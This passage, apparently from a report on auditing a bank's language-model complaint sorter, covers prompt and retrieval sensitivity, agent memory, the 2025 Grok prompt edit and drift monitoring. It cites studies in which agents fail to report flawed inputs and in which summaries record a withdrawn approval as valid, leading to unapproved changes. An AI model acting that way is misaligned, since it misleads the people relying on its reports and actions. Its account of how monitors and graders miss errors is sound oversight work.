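The easiest remedy is for the bank to add the model name in the provider's response, and any fingerprint the provider supplies, to the sorter's log. Facchini's own study left these out, so nobody can now establish which model answered in 2025. Logging them would also reveal many replacements, provided the response correctly identifies the model that answered.

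But a log can't show changes that leave the model's name the same. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 returned the same model name in September and October 2026, but its premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over those five weeks. This was one of the clearer changes in the study and survived correction at the level of founder names. Facchini can't say whether Anthropic changed something or the model simply varies that much between runs. Either explanation would give the bank a reason not to treat a matching name as proof that the model behaves the same way.

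Contractual notice would help when the provider replaces a model. Reading 59 complaints takes about ten hours, so even two weeks is enough time to test a successor. But if the successor fails, the bank may have to rewrite the prompt, fine-tune again or find another provider, so it needs the longer notice. The contract should also let the bank use both models for a time, so that it can run the same complaints through each and keep the old one until the new one passes. Its definition of a change should cover safety filters and default settings. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and a provider that serves thousands of customers from the same machines may be unable to keep an old configuration for one of them.

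Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or whenever a fingerprint changes. This uses testers' time better than auditing on a fixed schedule, but it depends entirely on the first two remedies. Somebody must also read the provider's changelog. At many companies that person would be an engineer who considers a redirect routine maintenance, so the bank's procedure should require engineers to tell the people responsible for testing the sorter about it.

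If the bank hosts the model itself, the provider no longer controls it, and the bank can rely on a baseline again. Renting an open model from a hosting company is not enough, because the company can withdraw it, as happened with DeepSeek-V3.1. A customer with its own copy of the public weights could have kept running that model. Self-hosting would require the bank to pay for hardware and specialist staff, and it could use only models whose developers release the weights. The bank would also have to replace the model eventually, and the new one would need the same testing as a model from a provider.

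## When prompts, documents or memory change and the model does not

A bank that holds its own copy of a model can prove that nobody has altered the weights. But the complaint sorter's decisions can still change overnight, because they also depend on the text the model receives with each complaint. The bank's staff, its other systems and its customers all contribute to that text.

### What the model reads

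Before the sorter routes a complaint, software assembles one long text, x, from several sources. The model then calculates p(y | x, θ), the probability of each queue y given that text and the model's weights θ. If θ is fixed, the same x gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences, but x is different for every complaint.

| Part of the text | Example at the bank | Who supplies it | Can the bank approve it before use? |
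|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The definition of a regulated complaint | Compliance and model teams | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | How to look up a customer's account | Model team or a software supplier | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from the overdraft terms | Product and legal teams | Yes, though not which passages a complaint will bring up |
| Memory | A note about an earlier correction | The sorter | Only if the bank holds new notes for review |
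| Tool results | The customer's recent payments | Other systems, with every case | No |
| User prompt | The complaint | The customer | No |

Change control can therefore cover the first three rows, and the fourth with some effort, but not the last two, which arrive from outside with every case. Many organisations will find that people who do not know the model exists, such as a product manager updating the overdraft terms, can change what an automated control does.

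### How much the wording matters

Early research tested edits that seem too trivial to need approval. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and separators. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect.

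Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring method. When a second language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. But when people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same grade under all 12 templates.

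Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, including GPT-4.1, with random sampling turned off. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but the grade changed on up to 23% of questions. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), researchers reworded questions about pathology slides for four systems and detected no loss of accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. A new wording seems to help with some cases and hurt with others. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to how the wording interacts with the example.

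*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports the test most like the complaint sorter's case. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Another model reworded the system prompt three times, keeping every rule and threshold. On 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the originals 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. At those rates, rewording the sorter's prompt without changing its rules would send between 565 and 785 of a month's 5,000 complaints to a different queue. This may overstate the effect of rewording, because rerunning the original prompt might also have changed some labels.

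An approver can't reliably predict such effects by reading the edit. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and varied only the phrasing of the request. The table shows how often eleven models complied.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
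| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

All five people who checked the first two instructions agreed that both asked for the same thing. "Avoid" did badly here but did best when the task was to produce data in a strict format, so the results don't yield a simple rule for writing prompts.

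Rerunning the same prompt won't show whether a small change to it would alter the output. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick 20 genes from a list using two similar prompts. Some models picked nearly the same genes each time they ran the same prompt, but their selections for the two prompts had little in common.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Stronger models are probably less sensitive to prompt wording on average. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 50 open models and found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that stronger models generally make fewer errors on any one rewording, but in its tests, which included GPT-5, models still answered some questions correctly at first and wrongly after a rewording.

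Recent models can still react strongly to wording. In Zhan and colleagues' test of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N". *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an alien creature and scored how far it departed from life on Earth. Across six wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Each model gave only ten responses to each reworded prompt, so chance may explain part of the spread. Inventing a creature also leaves much more room for variation than choosing a queue.

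### Agents, long sessions and memory

An agent takes in text from more places because it works through a task in several steps and uses tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 50 tasks, first in their original form and then with one deliberate flaw. The flaw was missing information, an irrelevant addition or an error, placed in the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier or the tool descriptions. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on professional work such as banking and law, and by 26.4% on tasks in everyday software. Some loss is natural because the edits changed the information, not just its wording.

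On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but with only ten models the trend was not statistically clear. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although the two are almost equally capable. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which the Flash model failed only after the edit, and in 27 of them it never mentioned that anything might be wrong. A bank therefore shouldn't count on an agent to report that a document in its store is out of date.

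Changing the instructions can have a larger effect. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use was 16% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use and 73% with one that stressed safety. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), adding a few instructions to a small model's system prompt improved its score on multi-step tasks by about as much as further training typically does, or more. A bank that sends retraining to a committee but lets any compliance officer edit the prompt is applying very different controls to changes that can have similarly large effects.

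Models can also follow their instructions less closely as a session goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested reason is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. This matters less for the sorter, which handles each complaint separately, than for a customer chatbot. An auditor who tested the chatbot only on single questions could miss this drift and pass it.

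Memory carries text from one session to the next, and the model often writes that text itself. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studies agents that summarise their work when their context window fills up and then continue from the summary. Two small open models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and treated a missing or withdrawn approval as valid in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded only the approval. The agent made the change in two of four runs of the next stage from that summary, and in none of the runs where neutral text replaced the false sentence. Replacing the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with a more specific one cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on tasks held back for testing.

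Old memory can also influence a new model. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through a series of related tasks and gave the new model the full history. A small model's success rate on later shopping tasks was about 35 points higher with a stronger model's history than with its own. Stronger models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history. If the bank tests a replacement for the sorter with an empty memory and then connects it to the old notes, it has not tested the system that went live.

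### The Grok prompt edit of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

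xAI already required code review for prompt changes, which normally means that a second person must approve an edit before it goes live. In the company's words, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted them, the process "was circumvented". xAI did not explain how, and it did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

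Grok appeared to be working normally the next day, and xAI announced that it had reversed the edit. It promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Publication helps only if the live system uses the published text. Somebody who can bypass review could edit the live prompt without updating the public copy.

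The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for a similar episode earlier that year, in February. Problems continued despite the new controls, and The Decoder later reported that xAI had reversed changes to Grok's prompt after racist responses. If those changes had gone through review, checks against unauthorised edits would not have stopped them.

Some ordinary control tests would have caught the May edit, but the most common one would not.

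| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Check the approvals for a sample of change requests | Misses the edit, because it bypassed the review that creates those records |
| Compare the live prompt with the last approved text | Finds the edit within a day if software makes the comparison daily |
| Review who can change the live prompt | Could find the weakness before anyone uses it |
| Try to publish an unreviewed edit on a test copy of the system | Shows whether the system blocks it |
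| Run the release test whenever the live prompt changes | Finds the edit, because even unrelated questions got political replies |
| Read 59 of the year's replies | Probably misses the edit |

The last row follows from the dates. If the edit was live for one day and traffic was steady, a random sample of 59 replies from the year has only a 15% chance of including any from that day. Comparing two text files takes much less work and would have revealed the edit. Here, the best way to prevent bad behaviour would have been to test the process claim that nobody changes the prompt without review. The February episode had already given auditors good reason to run that test.

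### A new document in the sorter's store

The sorter can change without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose that on 3 June the bank's branch team uploads a guide to small fees that advises branch staff to settle complaints about these fees informally. The advice is reasonable for branch staff, and nobody wrote it with the sorter in mind.

For each complaint, the sorter's search software scores every passage in the document store by its similarity to the complaint and gives the sorter the top four. For a typical complaint about a small fee, the top four used to score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.74. The new passage scores 0.80, so it replaces the one that scored 0.74, which contained the rule that a complaint is regulated if the customer alleges a breach of the account terms. The sorter now receives the advice to settle informally without the rule that should override it.

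Say 100 of the month's 5,000 complaints are regulated complaints about small fees. The sorter used to misroute five of them and now misroutes 70. Its total errors rise from 150 to 215, or from 3% to 4.3% of all complaints, which is still below a 5% limit. But each month another 65 customers have a deadline nobody is tracking. The weights, prompt and settings are the same as in May, and the last release test is still on file as a pass.

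### What a configuration record would show

The bank could find this change with a configuration record that numbers each version of the sorter. The software stores a hash of every part, including the document index and the tool list, and starts a new entry whenever a part changes. For each routing decision, it saves the version number and the identifiers of the passages the sorter received. The hash of the index should cover the search settings as well as the documents, because returning five passages instead of four also changes what the model reads.

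A record of a system's tools needs to include their descriptions as well as their names. When Xu and colleagues altered the tools available to one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description reduced the model's success rate by 21.1 points. Removing a tool reduced it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. The groups were small, but the likely explanation is that a missing tool causes an obvious error and a false description doesn't.

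With this record, the auditor would see a new entry on 3 June with no matching release and could list every decision that used the new passage. Comparing May's error rate with June's would give weak evidence about the cause, because the complaints also changed. The two studies in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) had this problem. The agent used the same model in both, but the second study had a rewritten system prompt and different participants, so either could explain the differences in the agent's behaviour. The auditor can avoid this by running the same June complaints through the sorter with and without the guide, much as Chu did with the summaries.

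The bank can also predict which complaints an upload could affect, but it can't do this for fine-tuning. Before the upload, it could run only the search step on last month's 5,000 complaints, once with the old index and once with the new one. If the search returns the same passages in the same order for a complaint, the model would receive the same text, so the upload cannot affect that decision. If the passages differ for 400 complaints, testers can concentrate on those. An edit to the system prompt could affect any complaint because the prompt is part of the model's input every time.

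The memory can be recorded too, but the sorter may add notes every day, and each note would start a new entry. Holding new notes until somebody approves them would be simpler, but the sorter would then learn more slowly from corrections.

No such arrangement works for the complaints, because the bank can log a letter after it arrives but can't approve the wording in advance or ask customers to keep to last year's. In their study, Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions, the part of the text that customers would write. If a consumer website publishes a template letter, hundreds of people may send the bank the same unfamiliar wording in a week, and the sorter could misroute nearly all of them even though its configuration has not changed since its last test.

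### No fixed population of inputs

The sorter's misrouting rate depends on both the configuration and the customers. Write P(x) for the probability that the next complaint is x, and e(x) for the probability that the sorter misroutes it. The rate is:

R = Σ P(x) e(x)

where the sum is over every possible complaint. The configuration determines e, so the bank can hold e nearly constant by freezing everything it controls. Customers determine P. A random sample of last year's complaints measures R for last year's mix, and it applies to next year only if P stays about the same.

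Auditors cannot test every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. Random sampling from these texts would not help, because almost all of them are gibberish. Sclar and colleagues called a full search intractable even for formatting alone.

The sorter is a fairly easy case because it does one job and the bank has a list of the complaints it has received. An assistant that answers any question, or an agent whose earlier actions affect what it reads next, has no equivalent list before people use it. Testers have to write their own cases, and the result covers only those cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared models' answers to 262 questions before and after rewording, and claimed robustness only for the rewordings it tested. Other rewordings could still change the answers.

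An auditor's conclusion about the sorter needs the same limits. An auditor can test the claim that version 31 of the sorter misrouted fewer than 5% of the complaints it received from June to August. No sample can support the broader claim that the sorter misroutes fewer than 5% of complaints. Anyone who relies on the June-to-August result in September is assuming that customers will write much as they did in the summer.

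## Continuous monitoring and the detection of drift

The bank can test whether this autumn's complaints still resemble last summer's by having somebody read a few every week and check where the sorter sent them. These checks will eventually reveal a rise in errors, whether it comes from a new version, a new document or a new kind of letter. The delay depends on how many complaints people read, how large the rise is and how long it takes to learn the right answers.

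### Who runs the monitor

The IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a guide issued in September 2025, distinguishes continuous monitoring from continuous auditing by who is responsible, since both may use the same techniques. Management designs and runs the monitoring checks and fixes the problems they reveal, while internal auditors use software to assess risks and controls throughout the year.

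That difference is easy to lose because auditors often write the first version of a check and then hand it to management. The IIA allows this but warns auditors not to take ownership of the monitoring, because doing so could impair their independence. Suppose the bank's auditors decide which complaints reviewers read, write the marking rules and set the error rate that triggers an alarm. If the sorter then fails without an alarm, the auditors would have to criticise their own design to report honestly. It would be safer for the complaints team to build the monitor with the auditors' advice. If the auditors have already built it, colleagues who took no part should test it.

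Auditors can do less testing when management monitors a process thoroughly, though they should first check that the monitoring is reliable. The guide also recommends matching the frequency of checks to the risk, for example by testing for duplicate payments daily and scanning for missing software patches monthly. It suggests checking automated controls in step with IT releases because changes to them "tend to be infrequent", but the sorter changes often.

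### From telephone bills to AI

*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the idea of continuous auditing to a 1989 paper on auditing databases. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed soon afterwards for the company's internal auditors.

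The auditing system described in Vasarhelyi (1996), *CPAS/CCM experiences*, extracted figures from copies of reports that a large computer system already produced and checked them against rules the auditors had defined. In a billing system, for instance, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. If the figures did not agree, the system could raise an alarm. Vasarhelyi recommended several levels of alarm, from minor faults in the auditing system itself to crises that top management should know about. The system could run tests every day that auditors would normally perform once a year.

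The billing rule works because the right answer can be calculated. The right queue for a letter about a late mortgage valuation can't be, so this kind of software can check the sorter's totals but not whether it sent each letter to the right queue. Vasarhelyi also found that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set alarm levels. The bank would have the same problem with each new version of the sorter, because a new version has no history.

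Minkkinen and colleagues proposed extending the method to AI, using software that automatically audits an AI system against norms and standards in nearly real time. They scored existing tools and frameworks on six criteria, such as automation and regular repetition, and only eight received five points or more. Even that count may be generous, because capAI, which received full marks, consists of a review protocol, a scorecard and a summary sheet that people have to fill in.

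*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how often auditors should examine the companies that develop the most capable models. These companies release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings can be out of date within months. The paper recommends yearly audits as a baseline, with quicker reviews after incidents. It recommends continuous auditing mainly for the systems around a model, such as access controls and logs, and describes it as the least mature of the options.

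Both papers raise the problem of infinite regress, in which the software that audits the AI needs auditing too, and so does whatever audits that software. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping the auditing software simple and transparent. A weekly count of errors is simpler and more transparent than a second AI system.

### Testing every case

Software that runs all year can check every record, which seems to remove the need for samples. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards for auditors who analyse data in this way, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If the analysis identifies unusual items, the auditor should determine whether they indicate errors in the accounts or deficient controls. Auditors must also evaluate whether electronic information the company received from outside is reliable, for instance by testing whether anyone has modified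 it.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, records in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) that some commenters asked whether a clean result for a whole population would be sufficient evidence. The Board declined to say because too much depends on the circumstances. The notice gives the example of a program that uses the company's own records to match every quantity invoiced with the quantity shipped. Even if everything matches, the auditor may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders.

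The amendments concern company accounts, but the same reasoning applies to the sorter. Software can confirm that all 60,000 of the year's complaints have a queue, a date and a version number. It can also compare the sorter's log with the number of letters the bank received, to detect any that bypassed the sorter. These tests have no sampling error and support process claims. To check that every complaint was routed correctly, the software would need to reliably identify the right queue for each one, and a bank with such software could use it in place of the sorter.

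### The population stability index

One way to avoid this difficulty is to monitor the inputs instead of the errors. Banks do this with credit scorecards, which estimate the probability that a customer will default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. The bank must wait a year to find out whether about five of them default, but it can see immediately whether its new customers differ from those it used to build the scorecard.

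The usual measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides cases into groups and compares each group's share now, a, with its share at the baseline, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so shifts in different groups cannot cancel out. Suppose 10% of the bank's complaints were handwritten at the baseline and 20% are now. The handwritten group contributes 0.10 × ln(2), or 0.069, and the typed group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.012. The index is 0.081.

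A rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Lewis treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. By this rule, the handwriting shift is not substantial. But if the sorter misroutes 1% of typed complaints and 11% of handwritten ones, the shift has raised its overall error rate from 2% to 3%.

The thresholds have little statistical basis. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes. Both rates depend heavily on the number of cases. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. With ten groups and 100 cases, the index will exceed 0.1 by chance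 about 35% of the time. With 5,000 cases, it will exceed 0.0034 by chance only 5% of the time, so a value of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real shift, but someone following the rule would dismiss it. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) likewise concludes that following the rule leads to rebuilding a model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

A significance test has the opposite fault in large samples, where it can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would rebuild a scorecard over such a small change. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain. The overlap is the sum, across all groups, of the smaller of the two shares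 in each group. In the handwriting example it is 90%.

None of these measures can detect pure concept drift. Suppose the regulator widens its definition of a regulated complaint, and 5% of complaints that belonged in the ordinary queue now belong in the regulated one. The misrouting rate rises from 2% to about 7%. But customers write exactly as before, so a equals e in every group, and each term of the index is zero times ln(1), or zero. An index of the sorter's outputs would also stay at zero, because the sorter still sends the same letters to the same queues. In practice, chance would keep both indexes slightly above zero.

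The index can also rise when nothing is wrong. In another example from the same paper, a scorecard treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign. Every customer gains an enquiry without becoming more likely to default.

### Control charts

To detect concept drift, somebody has to compare the sorter's decisions with the right answers. The simplest way to follow the results is a control chart, which plots the error rate each week against a fixed limit. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal rate. For a normal rate p and n reviewed cases, it is:

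p + 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the sorter normally misroutes 2% of complaints and reviewers read 200 at random each week. The limit is 4.97%, so ten or more misroutings trigger an alarm. If the true rate jumps to 5%, reviewers will find ten on average, and the chance of an alarm is 55% each week. The average wait for an alarm is one divided by that chance, or 1.8 weeks.

If the bank samples 50 complaints a week, four misroutings trigger an alarm. After the same jump, the chance of an alarm is 24% a week, so the average wait is 4.2 weeks, and about one time in nine there would still be no alarm after eight weeks. At ten minutes a complaint, the larger sample takes 33 hours a week and the smaller one about eight, so the bank would be paying for most of an extra employee to detect the jump a little over two weeks sooner, on average.

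A control chart is slow to detect small changes because it considers each week separately. Eight misroutings in 200 would not trigger an alarm, even if the same thing happened five weeks in a row. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test keeps a running total instead. Writing x for the number of misroutings in a week, the total S changes as follows:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 5)

The alarm sounds when S reaches 7. The normal count is four misroutings a week, so S usually stays near zero. If reviewers find 7, 6, 8 and 7 misroutings in successive weeks, S rises to 2, 3, 6 and 8, and the alarm sounds in the fourth week. The control chart would not have triggered an alarm in any of the four weeks.

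Other values could be used, but 5 and 7 produce false alarms about as often as the control chart does and are good at detecting a rise to 3%. The table gives the average number of weeks to an alarm, assuming 200 reviewed complaints a week.

| True misrouting rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, so any alarm is false | 134 | 115 |
| 3% | 12 | 7 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM test takes a little over half as long as the other test to detect the smaller rise and is no better for the larger one. A bank could run both, but it would get more false alarms.

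### Waiting for the right answer

These delays don't include the time reviewers need to reach their answers. That time is short for the sorter, because a reviewer who knows the rules can usually judge a complaint by reading it. If the review takes a week, the bank will learn of a jump in the error rate to 5% after about three weeks. By then, at roughly 1,150 complaints a week, the sorter will have misrouted about 100 more complaints than usual.

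Suppose the bank saves money by not reading complaints and instead counts customers who write again because nobody answered them in time. If those letters take eight weeks to arrive, the total delay is about ten weeks and the extra misroutings come to about 350. The bank would also miss customers who never write again.

Outcomes take much longer to arrive in credit scoring. If the relationship between customers' attributes and their risk changes in January, the bank will not have complete 12-month outcomes for January's customers until the following January. It could check for missed payments after three months as an early sign, but a customer who has missed one payment may still recover. Banks therefore rely on the stability index despite its faults.

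### Too many alarms

A bank would probably track more than one figure, because an average can conceal a problem with one product or one group of customers. Suppose it runs 40 independent checks every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Staff who investigate a false alarm almost every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously. To bring the weekly chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, the bank could limit the chance for each check to 0.125%, which is 5% divided by 40. But stricter limits slow detection. With 200 complaints a week, a check at the 5% level raises an alarm at eight misroutings and takes 1.3 weeks on average to detect a jump in the misrouting rate to 5%. At the 0.125% level, it raises an alarm at 12 misroutings and takes 3.3 weeks.

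The 200 complaints would also have to be shared among all 40 checks. If each check covered a separate group of customers, reviewers would read five complaints per group, too few to detect anything but a very large drop in performance. The bank would do better to choose a few groups where errors do the most harm, such as regulated complaints from customers in financial difficulty, and review more complaints from each.

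Real checks are seldom independent. If 20 of them involve mortgage complaints, one odd batch of mortgage letters could set off several at once. False alarms would then occur in fewer weeks than if the checks were independent, but those weeks would have more of them.

### How often deployed models get worse

The best-known figure on deterioration comes from a simulation in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022). The study trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Because the researchers trained the models themselves and tested them on historical records, 91% is not an estimate of how many deployed systems deteriorate. The models were also much simpler than the language model behind the sorter.

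Medical evidence is more mixed. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that treated the riskiest tenth of patients would have noticed little change, but one that treated everyone above a fixed probability would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

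A shock can change a system's output within weeks. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model at 24 US hospitals around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The count alone cannot show whether the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were probably sicker.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri et al., 2025) tested a monitor that detects shifts in a model's inputs without needing outcomes. The model predicted deaths, and the test used the records of more than 140,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. This supports monitoring inputs when outcomes arrive late, although the study used past records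 and did not test the monitor on a live ward.

The pandemic had an uneven effect on banks' machine-learning models. About 35% of banks in a 2020 Bank of England survey reported that it had harmed their models' performance, though these were the banks' own assessments and some may not yet have had the outcomes they needed to judge. Language models can also be stable for a time. Facchini repeated the start-up test on GPT-4.1 after five weeks and detected no change.

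These studies don't support a standard rate of decay that an auditor could apply to the sorter. A model can perform steadily for years by one measure while getting worse by another, so the auditor should first establish which measure the bank's decisions depend on.

### When a language model does the checking

Reading 200 complaints a week is expensive, and many organisations would prefer to have a second language model grade the sorter's decisions. This grader could check all 5,000 complaints a month, but it makes mistakes too, and its provider can change it, just as the sorter's can.

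Write s for the share of real misroutings that the grader catches and f for the share of correct decisions that it wrongly marks as errors. If the true error rate is r, the grader will report:

reported rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of misroutings and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions. If 2% of decisions are actually misrouted, it flags 4.5% of all decisions. The table shows what could happen after an update.

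| What changes | True rate | Grader catches | Grader wrongly flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| The grader becomes stricter | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| The sorter gets worse and the grader misses more | 5% | 40% | 3% | 4.9% |

The stricter grader would cause a false alarm. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because the sorter's error rate has more than doubled but the reported rate has barely moved. This could easily happen if the sorter and the grader use the same underlying model, since one update would change both. Even without an update, two copies of a model may misread the same letters in the same way.

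The bank can guard against this by having people grade a random sample of the complaints that the grader has marked. Their answers give estimates of s and f, which the bank can use to calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f) / (s − f). It should also rerun a fixed set of old letters through the grader every week. If many of the grader's answers change, the grader has changed, and the bank should estimate s and f again before trusting its chart. People still read complaints every week, but the grader can direct them to the ones it is most likely to have marked wrongly.

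### What a silent monitor proves

If the control chart has raised no alarm, an auditor can draw conclusions about the sorter's behaviour only up to a date some weeks in the past. With 200 reviewed complaints a week, a jump to 5% has a 4% chance of going undetected for four weeks. Without an alarm, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no such jump took place more than four weeks ago and has lasted since. With 50 complaints a week, that period grows from four weeks to 11. For a rise to 3%, it is 36 weeks even with 200 complaints a week. An auditor who needs a conclusion as of 31 December should therefore read extra complaints from December, whatever the chart shows.

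This reasoning assumes that the monitor works. The IIA suggests reviewing the anomalies the monitor has detected, how management responded, and the controls over the monitor, including its security and change control. These checks could reveal, for example, that somebody tired of false alarms had raised the limit from 10 misroutings to 15 without telling anyone. But if the monitor has recorded no anomalies, its records won't show whether the sorter is working well or the monitor is broken.

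The auditor can measure how reliably reviewers catch errors by seeding known ones. The auditor takes copies of complaints whose right queue is certain, records the wrong queue for each, and mixes them into the reviewers' weekly sample. The original complaints stay in their correct queues, so no customer is affected. If reviewers catch all 59 seeded errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would catch more than 95% of errors like these. If they catch 40 out of 50, the share they would catch is probably between 66% and 90%.

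Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would record a normal error rate of 2% as 1.6%, and a jump to 5% as a jump to 4%. If the bank had set its limit from the recorded rate, the average wait for an alarm would lengthen only from 1.8 weeks to about 2.5 weeks. The missed errors would do more harm to the reported error rate, which would be a fifth too low.

Seeded errors have to resemble real ones. A misrouted letter that demands compensation in its first line is easy to spot, so a test made up of such letters would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Past misroutings that the bank found by other means, such as customers' appeals, make better seeds.

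The auditor should also test what happens after reviewers find the errors. In a test copy of the monitor, the auditor can alter enough past decisions to raise the error rate to 5% and see when the alarm sounds. One week without an alarm would prove little, since even a chart that works as designed has a 45% chance of missing that error rate in a given week. The auditor should therefore repeat the test perhaps 20 times and compare the average delay with the expected 1.8 weeks. The auditor should also send at least one alarm to the people who would receive a real one, to find out how long they take to act and whether they know how to restore the previous version.

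Some of the seeds should be complaints whose correct queue changed when the regulator widened its definition. If the reviewers still use the old definition, they will mark the sorter's outdated decisions as correct. The chart, like the stability index, will then not show the concept drift, even though people are reading 200 complaints every week.

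## What bank supervisors expect of models that change

Long before banks used language models, they used other models that went out of date. Loan defaults are slow to appear, so a bank may approve thousands of loans with a faulty model before it notices. Supervisors have responded with guidance on model risk management, the practice of checking a model before and after its release. This practice comes closer than ordinary control testing to supporting claims about how a model behaves. But the current American guidance excludes generative AI, including the language model behind the complaint sorter.

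### How a bank checks a model

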